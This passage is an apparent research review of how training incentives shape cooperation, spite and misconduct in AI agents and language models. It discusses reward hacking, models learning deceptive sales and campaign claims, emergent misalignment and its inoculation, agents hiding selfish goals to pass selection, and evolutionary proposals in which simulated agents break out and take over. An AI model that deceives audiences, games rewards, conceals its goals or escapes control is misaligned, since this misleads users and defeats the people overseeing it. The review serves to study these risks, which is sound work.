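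Players also choose between two groups each round. In one, members can spend an extra allowance of 20 tokens on each other. Each token spent gives another member 1 token or takes away 3. If everyone joins this group, contributes all their other tokens and spends none of the allowance, each earns 52 tokens a round. If nobody contributes, each earns 40.

The table compares the models with people who played a similar game in a 2006 experiment. Free-riding means paying in 5 tokens or fewer.

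| Players | Average payment | Free-riding | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | Near 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 |
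| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

The last five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning often makes models less cooperative. The two o1 models fit this conclusion well, but o3-mini at medium effort never free-rode. Two of the five results also come from single runs, and the models differ in many ways besides reasoning and are all now more than a year and a half old. I would treat the result as a warning that more capable models aren't necessarily more cooperative, rather than as a rule about reasoning.

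The models' explanations suggest that they approached the game differently. Players in groups that became more cooperative gave cooperative arguments more often than players in groups where cooperation collapsed, by 63 percentage points. Players in the collapsing groups mentioned the Nash equilibrium more often, by 32 points. o1-mini may have treated the game as a textbook exercise with a known answer, but it behaved in much the same way when the researchers presented the game as a story, which counts somewhat against this idea. A model's stated reasons may also differ from whatever produced its choice.

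The last column bears on the worry that models will learn spite by imitating people. People punished more often than they rewarded, but every model did the opposite. Llama was as generous as people but hardly ever punished. The models' training data surely includes a great deal about revenge, so their training as assistants may have made them less likely to adopt punitive characters, though the experiment doesn't test this.

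Language models may stop behaving well when they have even a modest incentive not to. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), models playing the prisoner's dilemma and a public-goods game often failed to act morally when doing so lowered their payoff, even though the researchers had given the games an explicit moral context.

### Rewarding a model for giving

None of those models had been trained on the game. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Gemma2-2b, a small Google model, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their game is our donation game with 1 point added to every payoff. Two givers earn 3 each, two keepers earn 1 each, and a keeper who meets a giver earns 4 while the giver earns nothing.

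In the prompt, the researchers listed these payoffs and both players' previous moves, and asked for the move that would earn the most points. They called the moves "action1" and "action2" so that the model couldn't simply repeat what it had learned earlier about the prisoner's dilemma. They trained five models on each version of the reward for 1,000 episodes, using the same prompt throughout. The table shows how the reward for a single move changes when a model gives instead of keeping, and what the models learned when they played against tit-for-tat.

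| Reward | Effect of giving on the reward | What the models learned |
|---|---|---|
| Own points | −1 | To keep |
| Both players' points | +2 | To give |
| A 3-point penalty for refusing a partner who gave last time | +3 if the partner gave, otherwise 0 | Almost never to refuse a giver, and to give in general |
| Own points and the penalty | +2 if the partner gave, otherwise −1 | To avoid refusing a giver, while giving and keeping about equally often overall |

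The models in the first row learned to keep, even though a player who always gives to tit-for-tat earns 3 points a round and one who always keeps soon earns only 1. The reward for each move was that round's points, and the training apparently gave the model no credit for what its partner did next. Someone who knew only the rules of the repeated game would have expected these models to learn to give, so predicting the result also required knowing how the algorithm assigned credit.

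In the third row, giving and keeping earned the same reward once a partner had refused, so the incentives couldn't predict which the models would choose. In training, the models learned to give after a refusal, but they mostly kept in later tests against a partner that moved at random.

Tennant and colleagues also trained pairs of models against each other. Models rewarded for their own points or trained on the penalty alone played much as before, but those trained on the other two rewards kept somewhat more often. The researchers trained other models to earn their own points for 500 episodes, then on one of the two purely moral rewards for another 500. These models gave less during training than models that had received a moral reward throughout, but played much like them in later tests. The early selfish training seems to have had little lasting effect. Similarly, the maze agents' choices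 depended on what they had trained on but hardly on the order.

The researchers then tested the models on four other games with new names for the moves. Models trained on the penalty almost never refused a giver in any of them. Models trained on both players' points gave almost regardless of the payoffs or the partner's last move. In one of the new games, the players could earn the highest total only by choosing the move that corresponds to keeping, and these models did badly. They had learned to give rather than to maximize the total, which is unsurprising because giving had always maximized the total in training.

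Some of what the models learned was tied to particular words. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the models didn't adjust properly. The trained models also tended to choose the same words in unrelated prompts that had no payoffs. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a moral reward can change a model's moves than that it can give the model a concern for others, though a larger model might have learned something more general.

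Models that trained against each other played the other games much like those that trained against tit-for-tat. This is useful evidence about whether habits learned among models carry over, but a two-move game is very different from the work that AI agents now do. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 on OpenAI agents that took part together in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, but that incident was not a controlled test of what their training had caused.

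### Winning customers, votes and attention

Tennant and colleagues included the moral value of each act in the reward. Businesses will more often reward models for sales or clicks and leave harm to the audience out of the reward. El and Zou (2025) studied this situation in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

In El and Zou's sales task, the model read the description of a real electronics product and wrote two pitches for it. GPT-4o-mini played twenty simulated customers with different biographies, each of whom read both pitches and chose one. El and Zou trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it, and discarded the other. They did the same for campaign statements based on candidates' biographies and for social media posts based on news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training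 and another 1,024 for testing. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict what each customer had thought of the pitches.

The losing pitch earned nothing, but neither pitch could make the other worse, so this contest gave the model no reason to harm a competitor. The audience could be harmed, because it judged only the messages and couldn't look anything up. A false claim that sounded good could win without penalty, so we would predict some increase in deception as a side effect of trying to win.

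El and Zou used GPT-4o to look for misconduct in the test messages. The table gives the share of messages that contained each kind of misconduct before and after the second version of the training.

| Misconduct | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading product claims | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
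| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Misconduct rose in nine of the ten cases, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful. One post, for example, gave a bombing's death toll as 80 instead of 78. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate. The first version of the training produced the same pattern, including the exception.

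Training also made the models slightly more persuasive. With the second version of the training, Llama's sales pitches won 55.9 percent of contests against the original model's, and Qwen's posts won 57.5 percent. People shown pairs of Llama's product pitches preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, so the simulated customers were a reasonable guide to real ones in this task. This test didn't measure whether people would have punished false claims they could check.

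The headline figures make the effect look larger than it is. The paper reports a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation, from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of Qwen's posts. It also pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two versions of the training. The version of Llama with the 6.3 percent sales gain had only a 5.7 percent rise in deceptive marketing.

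It is also unclear how much of the extra deception helped the models win. Misleading claims in Qwen's sales pitches rose from about nine to about thirteen in 1,024, while the trained model's pitches won only 50.5 percent of contests against the original model's. A comparison with models trained on randomly chosen pitches would help, because if their misconduct rose too, the audience's preferences could not be the whole cause.

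El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described only by features such as age, sex, education and income. Misleading product claims rose by 18 percent on average and populist rhetoric by 19 percent. But campaign disinformation didn't change on average, and posts encouraging unsafe behaviour became slightly less common. Disinformation in posts fell in three of the four combinations of model and training method. So the incentive to please an audience predicted some dishonesty fairly well, but the kind of dishonesty depended on who was in the audience.

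### The same act under a different description

In these experiments, changing what earned a reward changed what the models did, usually in the expected direction. The strongest evidence against predicting from incentives alone comes from a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which the rewarded act stayed the same. They studied reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by cheating, in the kind of reinforcement learning Anthropic uses for its production models.

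A model that learns to cheat on one kind of task may also start to misbehave elsewhere. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers substantially reduced this spread by changing the training prompts to make the cheating acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. Such a prompt might tell the model that reward hacking is allowed on coding tasks. The cheat still earned its reward, so a forecast based only on the scoring rule would have been the same with and without the new prompt, and wrong in at least one case.

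The prompt is part of the training game but not of the incentive structure. The result therefore doesn't rule out predicting a model's behavior from the whole training game, but the forecaster must consider what the model has been told about its action.

In reinforcement learning, however, a model produces its own training examples, so a new prompt could also change how often it cheats and which cheats it finds. Other researchers have avoided this by training models to imitate a fixed set of answers. Much of this work follows a 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to write insecure code without being asked and without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, a result the researchers called emergent misalignment.

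Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the users' requests to ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. These models didn't become broadly misaligned in the standard tests. The researchers suggested that this was because the requests gave a reason for the insecure code other than bad intentions on the assistant's part.

Suppose a model gives 99 percent weight to an honest character and 1 percent to a malicious one. The honest character slips insecure code into an ordinary answer once in a thousand times, and the malicious one does so half the time. The malicious character is then 500 times as likely to write such an answer, so training on a single example raises its weight from 1 percent to about 83 percent. If a teacher has asked for insecure code, both characters might write it 90 percent of the time, and the example doesn't change their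 weights. Neural networks don't literally calculate these weights, but the arithmetic shows why training on the same answer could have very different effects depending on what was asked.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on three sets of answers that normally cause emergent misalignment, adding the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the prompt during training. When they removed the line for testing, the models were much less misaligned than models trained without it, though they kept the narrow habit from the training answers, such as writing insecure code. Prompts of similar form that didn't describe the bad behaviour had no such benefit.

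One of the three sets contained only unusual tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Nobody gains or loses from such answers, so an analysis of who helps or harms whom would predict nothing about how the model would later treat people. Training on this set still caused some broad misalignment, and the line about malice reduced it. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model somehow associates these tastes with bad intentions. This is hard to confirm, but the payoffs do not seem to explain the result.

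They propose that an instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model's general conduct less. To test this, they first taught another model that a character called Alice writes in capital letters and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these invented associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned them. So the effect of a prompt depends on what the model has already learned, as we would expect if training selects among existing characters.

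In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the bad behavior itself. They trained a model on programming answers that passed the one visible test because the expected result was written into the code, and that would fail on other inputs. When the training prompts asked for this kind of answer, the model later cheated less and wrote correct programs more often than one trained on the same answers with ordinary prompts.

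The researchers also tested whether asking for hostility during training makes a model less hostile later. They collected replies from a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds, and kept those that were both persuasive and toxic. A model trained on such replies can learn hostility directly from people. The researchers paired the replies with prompts that asked for a mean or harassing reply. With four of the five such prompts, the trained model was later less hostile and slightly more persuasive than one trained without such a request. At least for this kind of hostility, what a model learns from spiteful replies depends on whether the prompt presents the spite as something the user wanted.

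However, small changes in wording can matter a lot. In a mathematics task where the training answers taught models to agree with the user, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". I doubt anyone would have predicted this from the meaning of the two sentences.

Developers can better predict which prompts will work by testing them on the model before training. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each prompt brought out the bad behaviour before training, and compared this with how well the prompt later prevented the model from learning it. The correlations were between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases. In the fifth, none of the prompts brought out any cheating, because that model hadn't yet learned to follow instructions, so the test couldn't be used to choose between prompts.

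In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it read the test questions before any narrow training, and could use this to predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The training data and the score were the same for every question, which suggests that a forecast should start from the model. They also varied the learning schedule to see whether the model could learn the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned in general. They found no strong examples, which is modest evidence for low path dependence.

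El and Zou told the models they were training to win customers to be truthful, but then trained them on whichever pitch won, even if it contained a false claim. Such training might teach a model to ignore instructions as well as to exaggerate. If so, a prompt that openly allowed exaggeration could confine the damage to sales pitches, which would be worth testing.

### Misconduct that depends on a cue

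A model that behaves well in standard tests may still misbehave when a question resembles its training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the insecure code that users had requested for legitimate purposes. As in the original study, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers put the same questions inside a note about preparing class materials, 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with only 0.3 percent for GPT-4o. In the two-character example, a legitimate request gave the malicious character no extra weight, which makes that account at best incomplete for GPT-4.1.

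Mixing bad examples with good ones had a similar result. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7 percent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

The gap was larger for insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues mixed it with ordinary helpful answers in different proportions. Even when 90 percent of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of ordinary questions. When they asked it to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 25 percent. With only 20 percent insecure code in training, the rate for Python-formatted answers was still 22.3 percent. The models seem to have learned different characters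 for different contexts. Similarly, Craig and Muir's hens lived peacefully in cages but fought when put together in pairs.

Inoculation prompts can become cues for the behavior they were meant to prevent. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the line about a malicious assistant gave misaligned answers when a prompt told them to be truth-seeking, but the same prompt had no such effect on the original model. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, using a prompt that told them to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without that prompt, most of these models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31 percent of the time. The inoculated models did so almost every time when the prompt was included, and some did so even when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

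These experiments trained models on fixed answers, whereas Anthropic's models learned from their own attempts and wrote out their reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tried to approximate each of these conditions. They had GPT-4.1 produce false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt and then trained it on those answers. With the same prompt at test time, the model gave misaligned answers to 11.6 percent of unrelated questions, compared with 21.6 percent for a version trained on another model's answers. Prompts that were only similar, or opposite in meaning, no longer caused any misalignment. Including written reasoning in the training examples also helped. But MacDiarmid and colleagues had found a model that still misbehaved in some contexts after ordinary training from human feedback. So inoculation may work better in production training than in most of these experiments,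 but it probably doesn't remove the problem.

Further training on good behaviour reduces misconduct even when a cue is present, but may not eliminate it. A GPT-4o model that had learned from insecure code was then trained on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers. Afterwards, it gave misaligned answers to about 0.4 percent of questions in the Python format, roughly ten times its rate on ordinary questions. At that rate, a widely used model could still give many misaligned answers. A developer who has kept the training data can at least look for such cues by writing test questions that copy the topics, formats and any reasons for bad behaviour found in the data.

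## What follows for training AI by a process like evolution?

When agents train together, they produce much of each other's experience during training, so developers can't read it in advance as they could a fixed set of answers. Richard Ngo's *Multi-agent safety* (2020) considers this kind of training. A program that learns Go by playing against itself always faces an opponent of about the right strength, and a large simulated world of competing and cooperating agents might similarly provide suitable challenges for developing general intelligence. Ngo predicted that the reward function would not directly encourage the most interesting behaviour in such a world. Agents rewarded only for getting food might work out the physics of their world, invent ways to communicate, or form coalitions, because these help when other agents want the food too.

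If so, a developer can't work out the incentives from the scoring rule alone. Suppose agents earn one point per apple. Two agents that guard a tree together get 6 apples each, while an agent that forages alone gets 5. Once most of the others have paired up and taken the best trees, a lone agent gets only 2. Having an ally now gains an agent 4 apples instead of 1, although the scoring rule hasn't changed. A forecast made at the start of training therefore needs revising as the agents change.

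### Motives that form early

Ngo mainly worries about what such agents would come to want. Gathering resources and building coalitions would help in almost every situation, so a long period of training might make agents value them for their own sake. If a developer then briefly retrained one of these agents to run a company, the agent could lose its desire to hoard resources, or it could keep the desire and work out that obedience is the best way to get more later. It would appear to be a good chief executive in either case. Ngo thinks it would more likely keep the desire, because that takes only one new inference, whereas losing it means undoing something that training had reinforced for a very long time.

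As a remedy, Ngo suggests putting human instructions into the simulated world during the long period of training, with large rewards for following them. The instructions should often conflict with what the agents already want, and perhaps with what people would want in the real world, so that only obedience reliably earns the reward. But some motives are useful whatever the instructions are. For example, an agent told to dig ditches and one told to fill them in both need shovels, and both do better with helpers.

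Readers of the essay suggested ways training for obedience could go wrong. Agents might obey only because they expect to die in the simulation if they don't, and stop once they are out of it. They might also exploit each other's obedience. For example, if everyone obeys a voice from the sky, an agent could get food from the others by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food". Selection would then favour agents that ignore instructions that aren't in the usual format, and these agents might ignore a real person who phrased a request differently.

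Another reader pointed out that agents could, like the chief executive, treat obedience as a means to their existing goals. Ngo hoped that timing would make a difference, since instructions could start perhaps a fifth of the way through training instead of at the end. The evidence on timing is mixed and comes from small systems. Tennant and colleagues trained language models first to be selfish and then on moral rewards, and the selfish training had little lasting effect. But Brown and Young's maze agents often kept preferences from their first stage. Neither experiment involved an agent that could see obedience as a way to pursue an earlier goal.

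### Copying human evolution

If developers can't specify good values, they might try to copy the process that produced ours. Thomas Kwa explores this idea in *Can we simulate human evolution to create a somewhat aligned AGI?*, where AGI means an AI with general abilities like a person's. Kwa gives the plan less than a 20 percent chance of being a good idea and offers it as a fallback in case nobody finds a way to give an AI human values directly.

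Developers would first identify the features of human evolution that shaped our values. Candidates include the ability to learn what others think by questioning them, and the tendency to form lasting couples. Developers would then build training environments with as many of these features as they could. As the agents approached human ability, developers might selectively breed them for traits such as cooperativeness and wide moral concern. Finally, the agents would become superintelligent, break out of the simulation and take over Earth before anyone built a worse AI.

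Kwa lists six conditions for this to work:

- What humanlike aliens would want after long reflection is at least half as good, by human standards, as what humans would want.
- The plan is easier than giving an AI human values directly.
- The simplified training produces values close to those of such aliens.
- The training is not much more expensive than training an AI without regard to its values.
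- The resulting agents don't build a dangerous AI of their own.
- Working on the plan doesn't give people the means to build one.

If each of the six conditions independently had a 75 percent chance of holding, all six would hold about 18 percent of the time.

Kwa argues that the condition about aliens could be met even if human values are fragile, meaning that a future without just one of them, such as our love of novelty, could be nearly worthless. The process that produced those values may not be fragile, so a slightly different evolutionary history might have led to creatures whose future we would still largely approve of. Kwa takes seriously the possibility that fewer than 100 features of our evolution would be enough to recover half the value. But human evolution happened only once, so it would be very hard to check which features are needed.

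Cost is probably the biggest obstacle. Simulated children wouldn't need 20 years to grow up, and simulated parents wouldn't have to feed bodies that weigh fifty times as much as their brains. Kwa is confident that such savings would cut the computation by several orders of magnitude, but still expects the plan to be too expensive to compete. Developers might accept a method that costs three times as much as the dangerous alternative, but perhaps not one that costs a thousand times as much. If each feature of human evolution they reproduced raised the cost of training by 10 percent, only eleven would fit within the threefold limit, and a hundred would multiply the cost by almost 14,000.

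Cheaper versions would also copy less of the evolutionary process. One reader observed that if developers replace evolution with ordinary training, learned memories with downloaded ones, and the ancestral environment with a video game, they are basically training a network to do things that seem nice and hoping for the best.

Another reader thought that the plan's cost alone made it irrelevant, and that it could succeed only by a very low standard, since the result might be no better than a hot-tempered, cruel person who grew up on an alien planet. The reader was fairly optimistic about meeting that standard without simulating evolution. The reader also doubted that the simulated aliens would avoid building dangerous AI. Kwa suggests warning them about it and stopping the simulation if they try to build it, but they could still do so after escaping. Competition might also favour minds without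 social instincts, in which case the aliens could lose their kindness by modifying themselves.

### Would positive-sum games be enough?

A third reader thought that Kwa's plan requires far more than is necessary, because many human values could emerge when agents repeatedly play games in which everyone can gain. Such games might produce a preference for outcomes that benefit everyone, a dislike of betrayal, and something like the golden rule. The reader thought concern for weaker beings, such as animals, was an exception, and suggested producing it with a game in which players don't know whether they will be the human or the animal in the next round.

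We can test this suggestion with a variant of the donation game. In each round, a coin toss makes one player strong and the other weak, and the strong player can give up 1 point to give the weak player 3. Two players who always help each earn an average of 1 point per round. But if players meet only once, someone who never helps earns an average of 1.5 points among helpers, so swapping roles isn't enough to reward helping.

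Repeated meetings can provide the missing incentive. Suppose each player stops helping forever once the other refuses. A player who refuses then saves 1 point now but loses an average of 1 point in every later round, so helping earns more points if the players can expect more than one further round. This requires the chance of another round to be more than one half after each round. An agent trained in this game may learn to help only those who could be strong later, which excludes real animals because they never get a turn as the strong player.

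Matching agents with copies of themselves and comparing whole versions would also work, and it wouldn't require memory. But the agents might learn to help only their own kind, and they would get no practice with a being that is always weak. Developers would have to include such beings in the game and count their payoffs in the score.

### Testing a simulated society

Another possibility is to let a simulated society develop and check how it turned out before trusting it. Kwa refers to an earlier thought experiment by the AI researcher Paul Christiano about which AIs would make good successors to humanity. Christiano imagined simulating the evolution of an intelligent alien species and handing over control only if the aliens proved nice. To pass, they would have to be willing to give a simulated civilisation control rather than accept a serious risk of extinction. They would also have to be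 choosy, because aliens who would hand control to anyone might pass it to someone cruel. Christiano considered the plan wildly impractical.

If nice civilisations were rare, many of those that passed even an accurate test would not be nice. Suppose one in ten is nice and the test is right 95 percent of the time. Out of every 200 civilisations, 19 nice ones and 9 others would pass, so about a third of those that passed would not be nice.

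Jacob Cannell proposes a more detailed test in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*. Small societies of AI agents would grow up in simulated worlds where magic fills a role similar to that of modern technology, which they would lack. Eventually one agent would gain enough power to decide everyone's fate. It could give up its own life to revive and empower all the others, or rule forever at their expense. Human judges would score what the agents did, and developers could take the losers out of several worlds and ask them which winner's world they would prefer.

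The agents wouldn't know they were in a simulation and would never see their scores, so they couldn't learn to please the judges. Cannell would also control their religions, because an agent that expected a god to reward kindness would have a selfish reason to be kind. The test works better in a world where nobody believes this.

This addresses a serious weakness of ordinary tests, which is that an agent may recognise them. However, current language models learn from human text that is full of references to simulations and tests, so developers couldn't keep them ignorant of these. Cannell has in mind agents that know only their simulated world. Developers would use the simulations to evaluate the design of the agents' minds, and later train that design on real human knowledge. The simulated worlds can't show whether a design that produced kind wizards would also produce a kind agent with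 access to the internet.

The results would also depend on the agents' age. Cannell expects agents to seek knowledge and influence for themselves at first, because this drives their learning. He expects them to become altruistic as they learn to model what others want. If they change too early, they may learn poorly, and if they change too late, they may gain power while still selfish.

Cannell estimates that the method could require as little as one extra training run, since developers do many exploratory runs anyway. The estimate is plausible only if they explore mostly in simulated worlds.

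Developers would also need to test each design in many worlds. A design whose winners are selfish in 5 percent of worlds has a 36 percent chance of passing tests in 20 worlds in a row. If developers try ten such designs, at least one will almost certainly pass. Developers who choose designs by their test scores are selecting for whatever passes the test, even though the agents never learn those scores. They can reduce this problem by retesting the chosen design in new worlds.

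### Natural selection or domestication?

Kwa and Cannell imagine developers who set up evolution on purpose. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will shape AI even if nobody intends it. Boudry and Friederich set out and reply to this argument in *The Selfish Machine?*. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that some variants spread more than others, and that offspring resemble their parents. AI systems in a competitive market meet all three conditions. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to adopt whichever agents work best and to let them make more and more decisions. An agent that breaks the law whenever it won't get caught has more options than one that never breaks it, so the less scrupulous agent may spread.

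Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet the three conditions, but point out that dogs meet them too. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich consider a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and they argue that AI systems have so far been domesticated in this sense. People decide which systems to develop and release, and they can reject those that seem selfish. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated systems aren't necessarily safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and could build AI weapons.

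However, controlling reproduction doesn't guarantee the result that breeders want. Pecking rose, for example, among birds that were selected individually. People who do the selecting will miss any harm they don't measure.

A small difference in how often developers catch unscrupulous agents can determine whether those agents spread. Suppose unscrupulous agents attract 10 percent more customers than scrupulous ones, and developers copy agents in proportion to their customers. If developers catch and withdraw 5 percent of the unscrupulous agents in each generation, the ratio of unscrupulous to scrupulous agents grows by 4.5 percent per generation. Starting from 1 percent of the population, unscrupulous agents would become the majority in about 105 generations. If developers catch 10 percent, the unscrupulous agents slowly die out. The two sides could therefore agree about how selection works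 and still disagree about how often people will notice misconduct.

Boudry and Friederich argue that competition can make technology safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, and both flying and nuclear power have become much safer. They admit that AI is harder to regulate because it has many more uses and its workings are hard to understand, but note that breeders managed for centuries without knowing about DNA. Breeding sometimes went wrong, and some new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous. But people notice when a plane crashes or a potato makes them ill, whereas they may be satisfied with an AI system that deceives them.

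An AI might also hide its selfishness to avoid being rejected. Boudry and Friederich reply that this explanation risks being circular, because such an AI would already have to be selfish. But an agent can have a reason to deceive without being selfish. One that wanted to cover the Earth in gardens would also have to survive selection to plant them. Boudry and Friederich's reply doesn't address this possibility, because they deliberately leave aside the argument that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to preserve itself and gain power.

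Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing power. In the calculation above, this would mean that nobody was withdrawing the unscrupulous agents. They add that intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. That could prevent a slow drift toward selfishness, but the result would depend on the AIs' goals when they took control.

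### What a designer can change

If a developer evolves agents in a shared world, copying only the top scorer can reward the runner-up for sabotaging the leader. The developer could instead copy every agent that reaches a fixed score, but more agents may pass than there is room for. If 20 agents pass and a lottery decides which ten to copy, each has a 50 percent chance. An agent that pushes one rival below the passing score raises its own chance to 10 in 19, or about 53 percent. This is a much weaker incentive to do harm, but it remains as long as places are limited.

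The developer could remove it by keeping several separate populations and taking one agent from each for every shared world. Agents would then compete for places only with members of their own population, whom they never meet. This extends the two-pool tournament that Oesterheld suggested. But agents would also never meet their own type, so assortment would give them no reason to help. The developer would have to reward helping in another way, for example by adding a share of the other agents' payoffs to each agent's score.

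Alternatively, the developer could fill each world with copies of one version and compare the worlds' total scores. Selection then rewards helping within a world, but the developer gets less information from the same number of agents, since a thousand agents in worlds of ten give only 100 scores to compare. Luck may then have more influence on which versions are selected, and the agents still have no reason to treat outsiders well.

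Repeated meetings reward helping if the agents can't tell which round is the last, but an agent that always meets the same partners may learn only to protect valuable relationships. The developer can add strangers, but the score must then count the strangers' payoffs too, as with the anonymous meetings discussed earlier.

If agents can see each other's motives, selection is more likely to favour altruism when one agent's effort makes the others want to do more. A developer who makes motives visible should therefore prefer tasks where effort has this effect. Software agents could in principle inspect each other's inner workings, which would make motives harder to fake. Humans can't be inspected this way, so an agent might learn to cooperate only with partners it can inspect, and treat humans as unknown and untrustworthy.

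Weak partners and outsiders also have to count in the score and appear often. If they are rare, an agent can refuse all of them and still get close to the best possible score.

Developers should also keep some kinds of partner out of training and use them for testing. If agents trained with nine kinds of partner treat a tenth kind well, they have probably learned something more general than a list of whom to help. Varying the partners' appearance, abilities and ways of asking for help would make this test more informative. Agents that pass might still treat humans differently, because humans may differ from any simulated partner in ways that matter to the agent.

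### Reducing spite without causing other problems

The four routes to spite that Macé and colleagues described for the Center on Long-Term Risk need different remedies. If spite directly raises an agent's score, the developer can change the scoring rule. If agents learn spite by imitating people, the developer could reduce it by removing vengeful examples from the training data, or by using prompts that present the hostility as something the user requested. Accidental betrayals can expose threats that are too harsh. Spite that works by making others give way is harder to discourage, because the advantage depends on how others respond. Training agents with partners who don't give in to threats would remove the reward for it.

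Any of these could backfire. If neither side will give in, a dispute over 2 points may turn into a fight in which each side loses 5. An agent that has seen no examples of revenge may fail to anticipate it in others. If the developer trains agents never to retaliate, others can exploit them without risk, and selection will favour the exploiters. Penalising visible hostility may teach an agent to hide its ill will, especially if the penalty depends on what it says rather than what it does. Even a dislike of inequality, which sounds kind, led some of the Harvest agents to fire at whoever was ahead.

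Research published since that 2023 report also makes it harder to rely on incentives alone. In the experiments with language models, training on the same answers produced either a hostile model or a well-behaved one, depending on the prompts. A developer could therefore remove every reward for harming a rival and still produce a hostile model. But the language models in the public-goods experiment punished much less than people did, so spite may be a smaller problem for current assistants than for agents that compete with each other for a long time.

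### Evolutionary methods in use

Many current evolutionary methods never put their candidate models in a shared environment. An evolution strategy makes many copies of one model, each with small random changes to its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer scores each copy, then moves the original model toward the changes that did better than average and away from those that did worse. If four copies score 2, 4, 6 and 8, the average is 5, so the update multiplies their changes by −3, −1, 1 and 3. In 2025, researchers used this method to tune language models with billions of weights.

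As with group-relative policy optimisation, comparing the copies with their average gives them no incentive to harm each other when each works alone. This changes if the task is a game between agents. Suppose the original model gives half the time in the donation game, and random changes produce one copy that gives 60 percent of the time and another that gives 40 percent. Each copy's average score depends on whom it plays.

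| The copy plays against | Gives 60% of the time | Gives 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A duplicate of itself | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| The original model | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The strategy compares whole versions of the model, so it moves the model toward giving when each copy plays its own duplicate. If the copies play the original model instead, the strategy moves it toward keeping, even though the game and the scoring rule are the same. If many different copies shared one world, a copy could also raise its score relative to the average by hurting all the others at once, so the developer would have to check for the incentives to harm described earlier.

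Other methods evolve programs instead of a model's weights. A language model proposes changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the system keeps the best programs as starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, works broadly like this. The programs compete to be kept, but a program that designs a computer chip or packs shapes into a box normally can't affect another's score. Selection also acts on the programs, not the language model that writes them, so it doesn't change how the model treats anyone unless developers later train the model on the results.

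The answer is different if the programs are agents that interact. In Core War, a game that programmers have played since the 1980s, programs share a computer's memory and win by making each other crash. A developer who evolved programs for this game would select directly for the ability to destroy rivals. A market of evolved trading programs would be less obviously hostile, but one program could still profit by misleading another.

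Programs that are supposed to run separately may also interact by accident, for example when one uses up a shared computer's memory and makes its rivals look slow. Programs can also influence each other through the language model, which reads earlier programs before writing new ones. A comment praising one program's approach might lead the model to copy that approach more often than the program's score justified. Developers can check for the first problem by rerunning each winner alone on a machine, and for the second by removing the comments before the model reads the code.
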